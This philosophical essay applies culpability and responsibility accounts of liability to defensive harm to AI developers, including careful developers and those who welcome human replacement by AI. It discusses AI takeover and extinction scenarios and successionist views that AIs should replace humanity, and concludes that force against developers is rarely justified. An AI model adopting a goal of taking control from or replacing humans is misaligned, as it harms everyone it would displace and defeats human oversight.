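# Culpability accounts of liability to defensive harm, applied to AI developers

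## What makes a person liable to defensive harm

In the ethics of self-defence, a person is liable to a particular harm when he has lost the right not to suffer it through his own conduct and the harm would avert a threat. Whoever then inflicts the harm does not wrong him. Philosophers disagree about what conduct makes a person liable. The legal philosophers Kimberly Kessler Ferzan and Larry Alexander defend the culpability account, on which only people who are to blame for a threat are liable, so blameless people who endanger others keep their rights. The best-known rival is the responsibility account of Jeff McMahan and Michael Otsuka, on which moral responsibility for an unjust threat is enough, even without blame.

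### Killing an attacker without wronging him

The least disputed case is attempted murder. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), Attacker is jealous of Victim's success and is trying to kill him, and Victim can save his own life only by throwing a grenade that will kill Attacker. Almost everyone except strict pacifists accepts that Victim may throw it, but it is harder to explain why. People have a strong right not to be killed, and Attacker presumably had that right before the attack. Throwing the grenade also doesn't save lives on balance, since one man dies either way.

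The usual explanation is that Attacker has no right against this killing in these circumstances. He has no standing to complain or claim compensation, and he may not fight back. Some philosophers say he forfeited the right by attacking. Others think the right never covered such circumstances, so he had nothing to forfeit. On both views, Victim does not wrong him by killing him.

McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes liability from desert. If a person deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when everyone could live. Liability alone gives no such reason, and killing a merely liable person is pointless and wrong when it would avert nothing. Defensive harm must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful means would avert the threat about as well. It must also be proportionate, meaning not excessive in relation to the harm it averts,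 so a woman may not use a flamethrower on someone who is about to slap her, even if she has no other way to prevent the slap.

### Lesser evil and excuse

Force can also be justified against a person who has kept all his rights. The lesser-evil justification, for example, permits harming someone when this prevents a much greater harm. In the standard example, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people onto a side-track, where it will kill one workman. Many people think that he may. Because the workman has done nothing to lose his right, the good must exceed the harm by a wide margin, and many think that someone owes compensation afterwards. Some philosophers hold that the workman may resist. McMahan accepts that averting a disaster might justify killing an innocent person, but adds that the killing would still wrong the victim.

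An excuse is weaker than a justification because it is only a reason not to blame someone for a wrongful act. McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, discusses an example of Ferzan's in which a man reasonably believes that a woman is about to shoot him, but she is an actor in a play and her gun is not loaded. If he kills her, he acts wrongly, because she has not lost her right not to be killed and he averts no harm. Few people would blame him, though. On Ferzan's view, as McMahan reports it, violence against an innocent person is unjustified even when the danger is real, so the defender has at most an excuse unless the harm is the lesser evil.

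Alexander (2013), in *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*, models the excuse on duress, the defence open to a person who does wrong because he faces a serious threat. The person in danger can plead that he was fighting for his life, but a passer-by who faces no threat to himself or his family cannot, and so needs the lesser-evil justification. Alexander leaves open whether "excuse" is the right word. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Quong, would call it a permission to give one's own life extra weight. If they are right, an innocent person who poses a threat may use the same permission against the defender, so two blameless people may each be entitled to try to kill the other.

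### Ferzan's condition

Ferzan (2012), in *Culpable Aggression*, states when a defender's force does not wrong its target. Her condition has two clauses, and either will do:

- (1a) The aggressor forms an intention to kill the defender purposefully, knowingly or recklessly. He has no justification or excuse. The defender can save his own life only by killing him.
- (1b) The aggressor purposefully, knowingly or recklessly does something that he is aware may make the defender believe that 1a is true, and he has no justification or excuse for doing it.

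If one of these conditions holds, a defender who uses force to repel the attack he perceives does not wrong the aggressor.

The natural reading of "an intention to kill recklessly", which sounds like a contradiction, is that the person intends the conduct and accepts its danger. Clause 1a does not require malice. Someone who decides to shoot at tin cans on a fence, knowing that children are playing behind it, has formed such an intention even though he hopes to hit only the cans.

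Clause 1b covers people who are not about to kill anyone, such as a prankster who points a realistic toy gun at a stranger and shouts a threat. It also seems to cover a would-be murderer who does not know his gun is empty. The defender does not need to kill him, so 1a fails, but the would-be murderer knows what people believe when someone points a gun at them. In 2005 McMahan used such a case to challenge culpability accounts, arguing that a man who poses no threat cannot be culpable for one. Ferzan's answer rests on the idea that if one person culpably puts another in a position where he must guess, the harm from a wrong guess should fall on the person who put him there.

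Both clauses use "if", so they give a sufficient condition for liability. Ferzan argues separately in the same article that culpability is also necessary, so that no blameless person is ever liable, by criticising the theories of McMahan and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Only this second claim protects people who act in good faith from liability.

### Four degrees of fault

Ferzan's three adverbs match terms in American criminal law. Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute introduced in 1962, sets out four degrees of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. According to Gregory Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* (2022), more than two-thirds of American states have adopted the Code in whole or in part.

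A person causes a harm purposely when causing it is his conscious aim. A man who plays loud music at two in the morning to keep his neighbour awake acts purposely. A person causes a harm knowingly when he is aware that his action is practically certain to cause it, whether or not he wants it. A man who gives a noisy party acts knowingly if he has no doubt that it will keep his neighbour awake, even if he feels sorry for her.

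Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where disregarding it is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend, aware that a car may be coming, is reckless. Negligence is the failure to notice a risk of this kind that one should have noticed, where the failure is a gross deviation from reasonable care. A driver who reverses out of his drive without looking or thinking of the children who play there is negligent.

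Ferzan names purpose, knowledge and recklessness in both of her clauses and leaves out negligence. The Code's default rule is the same, requiring at least recklessness when a criminal statute does not specify a level of fault. Alexander explicitly denies that negligence is culpable. On this view, a driver who negligently reverses without looking keeps his right not to be killed, even if a child is standing behind the car. A parent who could stop him only by shooting him would need the lesser-evil justification or an excuse.

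Lawyers use the four degrees to grade crimes. Under the Code, a purposeful killing is murder, a reckless one is typically manslaughter, and a negligent one is negligent homicide, a lesser crime still. Whether the degrees also rank people by how much blame they deserve is disputed. Antill reports that most moral philosophers now base blame on how a person responds to reasons, including how much weight he gives to other people's lives. On that view, he argues, a reckless or even a negligent killer can be more to blame than one who killed on purpose. This only slightly weakens Ferzan's condition, because she uses the degrees as a threshold and does not need them to rank people above it. But if some negligent killers are more to blame than some deliberate ones, she needs a separate argument for setting the threshold between recklessness and negligence.

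### What follows from liability

Ferzan draws three consequences from the loss of the right. The first is that a defender may kill as many culpable aggressors as he needs to. If ten people set out together to murder one, each of the ten has lost his right, and the victim who kills all ten to survive has wronged none of them. In the trolley case, by contrast, the number of lives is decisive. Other philosophers find this consequence the hardest of the three to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many are reluctant to accept that there is no upper limit, above all where the attackers are liable but not fully culpable. But a limit is hard to justify, because if killing each attacker is proportionate, it is unclear how killing all of them could be disproportionate.

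The second consequence is that third parties may aid only the defender when the aggressor is culpable. When the aggressor is innocent, Alexander thinks a stranger must decide whom to aid by asking which outcome is the lesser evil. Suppose two innocent people are about to kill a third, perhaps by mistake. If numbers count, the stranger must not use force against the two, and might even be justified in stopping the third from killing them in self-defence.

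Third, the defender owes the aggressor no compensation for the harm. Compensation is due, if at all, to people whose rights someone has overridden, and the aggressor had lost the right not to be harmed in this way.

### Alexander's two aggressors

Alexander reaches a similar position without relying on the four degrees. On his account, a culpable aggressor intends to do something that he believes will impose risks of harm on others, and the facts as he believes them to be, weighted by how probable he thinks each one is, would not justify imposing those risks. Whether the aggressor himself thinks the risks are justified is irrelevant.

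Alexander judges an aggressor by the aggressor's own beliefs about the facts, but not by the aggressor's own moral views. Suppose a man burns garden rubbish against a shared wall to avoid driving to the dump. He thinks there is a one in fifty chance that the fire will spread and kill the family next door, and he considers that risk acceptable to save an afternoon. He is a culpable aggressor, because saving an afternoon does not justify a risk that large. If he had believed that the fire could not spread, he would be innocent, however foolish the belief. Only the believed risk matters, meaning the probability and size of the harm as the person acting estimates them, whatever the evidence or the truth.

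This single test covers both the planned murder and the selfish gamble, which differ in how culpable they are. For Alexander, the degree of culpability depends on the size and kind of harm risked, what the person believes the facts to be, his motives, and perhaps how carefully he deliberated, though motives cannot make a justifiable act culpable. Alexander's second condition does not include the Code's requirement that the risk be "substantial", so a person who believes he is imposing a small risk of a very great harm can be culpable if nothing he believes would justify it.

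A woman lying in wait for a man she intends to kill is already a culpable aggressor, even though she has not yet done anything. Alexander and Ferzan both hold that she does not yet deserve punishment, because she has committed no culpable act, but that her intention exposes her to preventive force. Culpability does not settle whether that force is justified. Alexander imagines someone who means to turn a trolley onto a man in order to kill him, unaware that this will save five trapped workers. The person turning the trolley is culpable, but anyone who knows about the five workers would not be justified in stopping him.

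An innocent aggressor is about to impose a risk that is unjustified on the facts as the victim or a third party sees them, but he is not culpable for it. According to Alexander, this may be because he believes the risk is smaller than the others think, because he believes in facts that would justify it, or because he is acting under duress. He may also not be a responsible agent at all, like a sleepwalker, a small child, or a person thrown off a roof. The first two reasons apply to sane adults acting freely on beliefs that others think are false. Alexander holds that all of these people are exactly as innocent as their victims, because innocence, unlike culpability, does not come in degrees.

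### The rival accounts and the case of AI

Three other accounts compete with the culpability account. *Self-Defense* (Thomson, 1991) made the causal account famous. On that account, a person is liable if he will otherwise violate someone's right not to be killed, whether or not he is at fault or even acting. On the responsibility account, he is liable if he is morally responsible for an unjust threat, for instance because he freely chose an activity that he knew to be risky. On Quong's moral status account, he must be responsible for the threat, and his act must be one that his evidence would permit only if his victims lacked rights they in fact have.

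All four accounts imply that the jealous attacker in the debate's opening case is liable. They differ on people who endanger others without being to blame, and the culpability account exempts the most of these people from liability. Its critics think it exempts too many. McMahan's main example of someone it wrongly exempts is a careful driver whose car goes out of control.

Some of the people who build the most capable general AI systems, or direct the building of them, say that such systems could cause a catastrophe. A developer who believes this and keeps building is taking what he believes to be a risk of catastrophe, and on the culpability account the next question is whether his other beliefs would justify taking it. Ferzan and Alexander developed their conditions using cases about gunmen, drivers and trolleys, and do not themselves extend them to AI developers. A culpable state of mind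 also would not settle what anyone may do to such a person. Clause 1a applies only where killing is the defender's only means of staying alive. Nobody facing a developer at a desk is in that position, because the developer's work depends on thousands of other people and remains open to regulation, litigation and public argument.

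## The careful driver: why blameless people who pose a threat keep their rights

The driver in McMahan's example keeps her car in good repair and is always careful and alert. One day a freak accident sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian. It will kill him unless he blows it up, with her inside, using an explosive device he happens to have. She intended no harm, took no risk she should have avoided, and missed no danger she should have noticed. She is blameless by stipulation, and the debate is about whether she has still lost her right not to be killed.

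### McMahan's case for liability

McMahan thinks that the careful driver has lost her right not to be killed. She is a responsible adult who freely chose to drive for her own purposes, knowing that there was a tiny chance of losing control of the car. Because driving imposes risks on other people, he thinks she should bear the harm when a risk turns out badly, even though the pedestrian could also have avoided the conflict by staying at home. He admits that this moral difference between them is slight. But a death can't be divided between two people, and he thinks it fairer that all the harm should fall on the person who took the risk. If they could share the harm, the pedestrian might have to. Suppose he could save his life by injuring the driver and accepting a minor injury himself. McMahan thinks that he might then wrong her by killing her.

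McMahan holds that the driver is liable to defensive harm despite her good conduct, because he judges her act by all the facts, including those nobody knew. It is reasonable to drive a car that seems sound, but not objectively justifiable to drive one that is about to go out of control. Her ignorance removes all blame but does not restore her right against being harmed in defence. McMahan compares this with strict liability in tort law, under which people must pay for some kinds of damage even if they took all due care. He concedes that actual tort law would not treat this driver so strictly. He thinks justice would be better served if it did, though the change might have bad effects.

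He reaches the same verdict on a householder. A man's car breaks down at night in an area where people think his identical twin, a notorious murderer who has escaped from prison, is hiding. Unaware of the escape, the man knocks at the nearest house to ask for a telephone. The frightened householder takes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. In a similar case of Otsuka's, someone projects a hologram of a pistol onto your hand as you hold it out to a foreign dignitary. The dignitary, who is used to threats on her life, draws a real pistol to shoot you. Otsuka regards her as blameless but morally responsible for the threat, because she is of sound mind, controls her actions and knows that what she is doing is dangerous.

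McMahan is less sure that the householder is liable than that the driver is. In some versions of the story, the householder could not discover the truth in the time he has, and McMahan grants that this householder may come closest to escaping liability. But the householder knows he is threatening someone, so he is responsible for making sure that the threat is not unjust.

McMahan exempts some people who act freely from liability. Suppose a villain has tied you to a bomb and rigged a stranger's mobile phone so that pressing "send" will set it off. The stranger is about to make an ordinary call. You cannot warn him, but you have a weapon. His free act will kill you, but McMahan says he is not liable, because he could not have foreseen the danger. On McMahan's view, a person is responsible for a threat only if the act is of a type known to carry some risk of serious harm, as driving is, or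 the person should have seen a risk in the circumstances. Making a call meets neither condition. McMahan therefore puts the caller in the same class as a man who was pushed off a cliff and will crush you when he lands.

### Mines by the roadside

Ferzan and Alexander think the pedestrian also imposes the kind of risk that McMahan holds against the driver. Alexander calls this risk "Coasean", after the economist Ronald Coase, who treated conflicts between neighbouring activities as problems that both parties help to create. A pedestrian who carries a device that can blow up cars, and is ready to use it, imposes a foreseeable risk on careful drivers whenever he walks near a road. In Ferzan's version, he plants mines along the roadside to destroy any car that goes out of control and would otherwise hit him. Like the driver, he has freely chosen to do something he knows may kill an innocent person.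 If the driver loses her right by taking a foreseeable risk, the pedestrian should lose his too.

McMahan could reply that the mines kill only drivers who are about to kill the pedestrian, whereas the car threatens someone who has done nothing. But this helps only if killing such a driver does not wrong her, which is the point in dispute. He has a better reply in a variation of the case, where the runaway car threatens another driver who has exposed people to the same risk. McMahan thinks most people would still let the threatened driver defend himself, and would not let the driver of the runaway car strike first to stop him. If they are right, two people who take equal risks can end up with different rights, which McMahan takes to show that causing the threat matters. But Ferzan and Alexander have no reason to accept the intuition, because on their view the two drivers are equally innocent.

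Alexander then argues that using that particular phone is a risky choice, though the caller does not realise how risky, just as the driver does not realise how risky her journey is. Given the facts, both acts are certain to endanger a life. They differ in believed risk, which most people would put higher for driving than for making a call. That difference is one of degree, and it can be reversed. An undercover agent in a terrorist cell, for example, might think it quite likely that someone has tampered with his phone. By stipulation, the driver's believed risk is also low enough to leave her blameless. For Alexander this makes her case and the caller's "perfectly symmetrical". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds a difference of degree here, which means that McMahan must let a small difference in foreseeability decide whether someone has lost the right to life.

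The size of a risk also depends on how one describes it, a point that Saba Bazargan (2014) takes up from Ferzan in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*. The chance that driving will kill somebody is not negligible, but the chance that driving safely in a well-maintained car will kill a child in a front garden, because of an unforeseeable mechanical failure, is negligible. On the narrow description, the driver looks just like the caller. Bazargan answers that a highly specific description leaves out all the other ways in which safe driving can hurt people. That seems right about driving, though he leaves open how to choose the right description in general. Susanne Burri (2020) presents a related dilemma. If people can foresee only the harms that they are at fault for overlooking, the careful driver could not foresee hers. If they can foresee every conceivable harm, other blameless people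 whom McMahan wants to exempt could foresee theirs too. Burri proposes a third understanding of foreseeability to escape the dilemma.

Alexander's reply ends with the claim that innocence has no degrees. Quong disagrees, and holds that the householder is liable and the driver is not, because only the householder relies on a false assumption about his victim's rights. Alexander answers with a driver called Alice, who is taking a very ill passenger to hospital along a narrow mountain road. A body too heavy to move blocks the way. She is 99.99 per cent sure that it is a corpse and decides to drive over it. A distant man with a rifle, who knows that the person is alive, shoots at her. Like the householder, Alice has assumed that someone lacks rights, and Alexander cannot see why gambling that a person is dead should differ from gambling that he is a murderer, or from taking any other reasonable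 risk that turns out badly.

### The pedestrian's missing justification

The chief objection to the culpability account is that it is too restrictive. If the driver keeps her right, the pedestrian wrongs her by killing her, and he cannot appeal to her liability to justify saving his own life. Quong raises the same objection about the twin. If the householder is blameless and therefore not liable, it seems the twin must let himself be stabbed.

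Alexander denies that this follows. Like anyone endangered by an innocent person, the twin may plead duress or claim a permission to put his own life first, so the two men may be in a tragic conflict. An informed third party has no more reason to help the twin than to help the householder, so he should not intervene unless something breaks the tie. Alexander suggests that, besides the number of lives, it might matter that one of the parties is close to finding a cure for cancer.

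Richard Arneson (2018), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, comes to a similar view. When two blameless people endanger each other, he thinks that morality favours neither, and that ideally a coin toss should decide who suffers. He also argues that culpability matters more than Thomson allowed. Most people would let a victim kill a whole gang of murderers to survive, but few would let him kill more than a handful of innocent people who endangered him by mistake. This gap would be hard to explain if blame made no difference. The argument supports the claim that culpable people have weaker protection, but it doesn't show that blameless people have full protection. Arneson notes that his main principle, "fault forfeits first", doesn't settle whether one may kill an innocent aggressor when nobody else is to blame.

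If the case is a tragic conflict, the pedestrian need not accept death, but there are awkward results. A passer-by who could stop the car would have to let it hit the pedestrian, and the driver would be free to kill him before he could use his device. McMahan finds it unjust that the driver may kill him, since she exposed him to the danger and would now be killing him for defending himself. Yet McMahan accepts such a symmetry in another case, where a pilot in a just war is about to bomb a military target and the explosion will kill civilians across the border in a neutral country. He thinks that the civilians may shoot the pilot down, that the pilot may kill them first, and that outsiders must not intervene. A defender of the culpability account can ask why the driver and the pedestrian are different. McMahan answers that the pilot's raid is justified on all the facts, whereas nothing justifies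 the driver in killing a pedestrian.

He does not regard this as decisive. He says most people have only "weak or doubtful intuitions" about the careful driver, so the case is a poor test of a theory. If so, it also gives only weak support to the charge that the culpability account is too restrictive. McMahan's own account is open to a similar charge, because he denies that the falling man and the caller are liable, while many people think their victims may kill them.

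According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if people may put their own lives first by killing an innocent aggressor, it is hard to explain why they may not also trample an innocent person who blocks their escape from danger. Quong and the philosopher Seth Lazar have proposed principles to limit this permission, and Helen Frowe, who also writes on defensive killing, discussed such limits critically in 2026. A defender with this permission may still have to consider the other person's innocence. Shannon Brandt Ford argues that if both people could survive by sharing the burden or risk, a defender must share it equally with someone who is not culpable, and that this duty weakens as the other person's culpability increases.

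### Liable to less than death

Bazargan takes a position between McMahan's and Alexander's. He calls the driver and the householder "minimally responsible threateners", meaning people who are somewhat responsible for a wrongful threat without being culpable for it. He thinks they are liable to some defensive harm but not to death. In the 2014 article, he proposes that a person is liable to no more than a percentage of the unjust harm she threatens, equal to her degree of responsibility for it. If the driver were 10 per cent responsible for a threatened death, she would be liable to a harm at most a tenth as bad as death. Nobody can measure responsibility this exactly, but the formula avoids what Bazargan finds "draconian" in the simpler view, on which any responsibility can expose a person to lethal force.

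On Bazargan's account, the pedestrian may still kill the driver if nothing less will save him. Her liability covers part of the harm. The rest is justified as the lesser evil, because it is better to kill someone who is liable to substantial harm than to let her kill someone who is liable to none. A stranger may kill her to save the pedestrian on the same grounds.

In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) answers the culpability theorists' claim that pedestrians share responsibility by walking near roads. He moves the driver to a poor village where cars rarely appear. Because there are many villagers and few cars, the driver's chance of hitting somebody, though small, is much greater than any one villager's chance of being hit. A villager who goes for a walk has not taken part in a risky activity in any serious sense. This deals with the ordinary pedestrian but not with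 Ferzan's miner, since a villager who mined the road would impose a grave risk on every careful driver. But few pedestrians mine roads, so Ferzan's example works better as an objection to McMahan's principle than as a description of the risks drivers and pedestrians normally impose on each other.

Ferzan points out that the householder gambles with his life if he does not defend himself, and she denies that morality requires him to take that gamble. Bazargan replies that gambling with one's own life differs morally from gambling with someone else's. By attacking, the householder shifts the risk from himself to a man who may be innocent, so it is only fair that the householder bear some of the harm if the man is innocent.

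Ferzan also finds it unfair to hold the driver liable when she has behaved "in a cautious and admirable way". Bazargan responds with the example of an injured walker who breaks into an empty cabin for bandages. The walker is justified but owes the owner for the window and the supplies, so a person can do everything right and still have to bear a burden. Ferzan could accept that debt without accepting Bazargan's conclusion. Paying for a window is a much smaller burden than losing one's right against serious injury, and the driver could owe her victim compensation afterwards while keeping her right not to be attacked.

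Some writers who do not defend the culpability account also doubt the responsibility account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, Lazar argued in 2009 that doing something foreseeably risky and then having bizarre bad luck is not significant enough to defeat the strong constraint against killing. He also asked why the driver should bear all the harm when the pedestrian could foresee the danger too, and why they should not toss a coin instead. Others have changed the householder's story so that the man at the door looks like a notorious child-killer and the householder has a child inside. The householder's evidence now indicates that he must use force. It seems unfair to treat that as a gamble he chose, though Quong disagrees.

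These criticisms have not persuaded philosophers to accept Ferzan's view. David Clark, arguing against Quong in 2026, holds that mistakes about whether one's act endangers anybody can also make a person liable. On that view, the careful driver could be liable. Clark also thinks the best reading of Quong's central idea supports Thomson's causal account, which protects blameless people least of the four.

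### The careful developer

Suppose a developer builds an AI model and takes every precaution that a reasonable person in his position would take. He tests it, lets outsiders test it, restricts what it can access and delays its release until he has dealt with every problem found. He judges the remaining risk to be tiny. But the model has a flaw that nobody could have found, and it is now about to kill people as a result. McMahan and Bazargan do not discuss such a person either.

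On the culpability account, the developer keeps his rights despite his bad luck, provided the benefits he expects would justify the risk he believes he is taking. On McMahan's account, he resembles the driver more than the caller, because he knew his work could do serious harm and he could not objectively justify releasing a model that was in fact going to kill. Bazargan would presumably hold him liable to some harm short of death.

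McMahan and Alexander treat a developer's reasons for building a model differently. McMahan considers an ambulance driver whose vehicle goes out of control on the way to an accident. Most people hesitate to call that driver liable, but McMahan can find no principled place to draw a line between the ambulance driver, a parent taking a child to the doctor, someone taking a sick dog to the vet and someone driving to a philosophy talk. He concludes that a good reason for driving does not protect a driver from liability. By the same reasoning, a developer who hopes to cure diseases is as liable as one who hopes to get rich. For Alexander, the cures matter if the developer believes the model will lead to them.

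A developer may be liable even if only his model poses the threat. McMahan says that a murderer's mother is not liable for having had a child, even if she knew there was a tiny chance that he would grow up to kill, because giving birth does not cause the son's later acts in the right way. An official who devised the arguments that made torture legal is liable, even though someone else carries out the torture. A developer seems closer to the official, because he chooses what the model learns and what it can access, which gives him far more influence over its behaviour than a mother has over her grown son's.

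The developer resembles the careful driver in several respects. He freely chooses a useful activity, no precaution removes all of its risk, and he does not want the harm. The comparison is weaker on accepted practice. Quong exempts the careful driver because the practice of careful driving brings enough overall benefit to justify its risks, so nobody has a right that other people refrain from it. Frowe criticised this argument in 2022, and even if it is sound, it may not extend to the developer. Over more than a century, societies have settled who may drive, how fast and who pays after a crash, and accident records show roughly how dangerous driving is. Frontier AI has no such record, and people still dispute which precautions are enough and whether anyone should build the most capable systems at all. If the developer knows how little evidence there is, he may not really believe that the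 risk is tiny.

The benefits of AI are also shared less evenly than those of driving. Pedestrians gain from other people's driving, for example through deliveries and ambulances. Many people who never use an AI product may gain from medicines it helps to find, but much of the profit goes to the developer's company, while a catastrophe would fall on everyone. AI development is therefore closer to Bazargan's village, where a stranger drives past people who own no cars, than to an ordinary street. Unequal benefits do not by themselves make the developer culpable, but they count against him if he knows that most of the gain will be his own, since a private gain justifies less risk to others.

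The largest difference between the driver and the developer is the scale of the harm each risks. Suppose each believes the worst outcome has a one in ten million chance of happening. If the driver's worst outcome is one death, the expected toll is one ten-millionth of a death. If the developer's worst outcome is the death of all eight billion people, the expected toll is 800 deaths. Believing the odds are low is therefore not enough to put the developer in the careful driver's position. On Alexander's test, he could be culpable unless he also believes the benefits are very large. The comparison works well if the worst he risks is an ordinary accident, such as a software fault that makes a lorry swerve.

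The people at risk do not impose comparable risks on him either. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher 1972) set out a "paradigm of reciprocity", which looks at how much risk the parties to a lawsuit impose on each other and at possible excuses. Two motorists impose roughly equal risks on each other, as do two rival developers whose models might both escape control, but a farmer who has nothing to do with AI imposes no comparable risk on a developer. Ferzan's point about mines does not apply to the farmer, who has planted none. In the developer's case, the culpability theorist therefore has to rely on Alexander's point about the phone, that a risk too small to make someone blameworthy is also too small to make him lose his rights.

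If that is correct and the developer is innocent, he and the people his model threatens are in a tragic conflict, which the number of lives would decide in their favour. A third party could use force against him only as the lesser evil, and only if that would save them. The pedestrian can see the car coming and stop it with his explosive, but harming the developer would not stop a model that is already running on computers elsewhere, and he may be one of the few people who know how to shut it down. McMahan would call such harm pointless and wrong. Bazargan, who makes necessity part of liability, would say that the developer is not liable to it. Before the model fails, nobody can tell this developer apart from equally careful ones whose models will never hurt anyone.

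## The developer who welcomes human replacement: purpose and knowledge

The careful developer would be horrified if his model killed anyone. Some people in and around AI research think that AI should or will replace humanity and that this is good, a view critics call successionism. If any developer has a purpose to kill, the gravest of the Model Penal Code's four kinds of fault, one might expect him to be a successionist.

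### What successionists say

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, in 2025. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He argued that humanity has no government or consensus that could decide how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars, planets and life, and thinks people should be proud of it. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

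The economist Robin Hanson gives an evolutionary argument for welcoming human replacement. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on Overcoming Bias, he says that evolved creatures are wary of the rivals they live alongside but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He counts culture as well as DNA as inheritance. He therefore considers advanced AIs worthy descendants, since they are inheriting almost everything about human culture that they can.

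Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events and interviews about what he calls a "Worthy Successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) describes this as an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Some of his guests build AI. Faggella's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* introduces Sutton as a research scientist at Keen Technologies, a company working on artificial general intelligence.

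### Wanting a handover, expecting extinction, aiming at deaths

None of these statements proposes killing anybody. Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Hanson thinks descendants are worthier the less they hurt other descendants, a group that would include future humans. Wright's (2026) interview with Faggella covered which kinds of succession to avoid.

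The journalist David Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace if AIs decided to wipe out humanity. According to an extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* (October 2025), Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Landymore's report on Price's essay is headlined *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but in the text Landymore writes only that some of these people are "pretty okay with" that outcome. Accepting an outcome does not require hoping for it, and neither requires aiming at it.

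Suppose a developer wants AIs to take over government and science while people live comfortably and, over several centuries, choose to have fewer and fewer children. Humanity would end without anyone being killed, so this developer wants the species to end without wanting any person's death. Someone who wanted all humans gone within ten years, by contrast, would have to want people killed.

Another developer expects AIs to kill everyone, believes nothing can prevent it and has accepted it. He works on AI because the problems fascinate him. A third builds a system in order to kill people.

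A test from the trolley debate distinguishes these developers. *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing*, an article in the *California Law Review*, explains it by comparing someone who diverts a trolley towards a bystander with someone who pushes a bystander in front of it. If the bystander escapes, the person who diverted the trolley is relieved, but the person who pushed him has to drag him back. Suppose AIs take control and nobody dies. The developer who wanted a handover has everything he wanted, and the one who expected extinction only predicted wrongly. Only the developer who aimed at deaths has failed and would need to try again, so only he has the purpose of killing.

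Purpose also covers the means to an end. A developer who wants AIs in charge, and plans for them to kill anyone who resists, has the purpose of killing even if he would much prefer people to surrender. This is still true if he says he wants only to remove the resisters from power, when the removal he plans consists in killing them. The philosopher Philippa Foot made this point in 1967 about explorers who blow up a man stuck in the mouth of a cave, and who cannot seriously claim that they wanted only to blow him to pieces and did not intend his death.

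The word "successionism" can hide these differences. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* defines "true successionism" as the view that AIs should take over by killing humans or overriding their interests. It distinguishes this from "handoverism", the view that giving control to AIs that share human goals might serve people best. An account of liability also has to separate killing from overriding. Someone who plans to take political power from everyone without their consent aims at a serious wrong and might be liable to some harm for it, but he does not fall under Ferzan's clause 1a, which concerns killing. Many AI researchers also reject handoverism, and thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* counts Jan Leike and Boaz Barak among them.

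### From a belief to an intention

Ferzan's clause 1a and Alexander's definition of a culpable aggressor both require an intention, and a view about humanity's future is not enough. A retired professor who would be delighted to see AIs replace everyone but does nothing about it satisfies neither.

The harder case is someone who acts while hoping for the worst. Criminal lawyers have long discussed a nephew who persuades his rich uncle to take a flight, hoping that the plane will crash. The nephew believes the risk is the ordinary risk of flying, which people reasonably accept for a holiday, so on Alexander's account he is not culpable, whatever his motive. The same would be true of an engineer who privately hopes that AI will wipe people out but does the same cautious, well-tested work as his colleagues. If that hope leads him to skip a safety test, he imposes an extra risk that nothing he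 believes would justify.

Successionist beliefs may also be less of a motive than they appear. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* treats them as ideas that people combine to relieve a mental conflict. For example, arguments that humans are cruel or irrational make the risk of losing humanity easier to bear. If that is right, some developers adopt the view because it makes them more comfortable with work they were already doing for money or out of curiosity. They may still be culpable for the risks they take, but killing would not be their purpose.

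Ferzan's clause 1b, which covers the prankster with the toy gun, does not make anyone liable for talking about succession either. An academic who predicts in an interview that AI will succeed humanity has no reason to expect listeners to think he is about to kill them, and he is justified in arguing about the future. Even if a developer aimed at deaths, the necessity condition would normally permit no more than dismissing or arresting him.

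### Ten per cent is not knowledge

A developer who expects human extinction and accepts it does not have the purpose of killing, but he may have the next most serious degree of fault, which is knowledge. He acts knowingly if he is practically certain that his own model will kill people, even if he does not want it to.

The developer might answer that humans will be replaced whether he helps or not. This is a weak defence if his work brings the deaths forward, since killing someone always just means he dies sooner. It is stronger if he thinks a rival would release an equally deadly model on the same day. But if ten men shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and each shot would have killed him on its own, nobody concludes that all ten are innocent. Alexander's test gives a less certain answer here, because a developer who is convinced that everyone will die anyway may not believe he is adding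 to the risk.

Few developers claim to be certain of extinction. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent does not know that it will happen, however many people it would kill. A 10 per cent chance that all eight billion people will die gives an expected toll of 800 million. A developer who was certain that his product would kill 800 million people would be killing them knowingly, while one who took the 10 per cent risk would not, although the expected toll is the same.

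The Code reduces the oddity in its law of homicide. As Antill notes, the Code treats recklessness that shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life" as equivalent to purpose or knowledge, so a reckless killer can be guilty of murder. Alexander and Ferzan remove the oddity, because they treat all fault as unjustified risk-taking.

### A billion users and a motorway

A developer can be certain of harm without expecting any catastrophe. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and each year one user in ten million dies because of its bad advice. The firm should expect about 100 deaths a year, and if the deaths are independent, the chance of a year without any is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Managers who believe these figures know that somebody will die. The Code's definition of knowledge, read literally, applies to them.

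It would also apply to a road builder who approves a busy motorway and can be practically certain that people will die on it over the years. If the road is well designed, and especially if it replaces a more dangerous one, hardly anyone would call him culpable.

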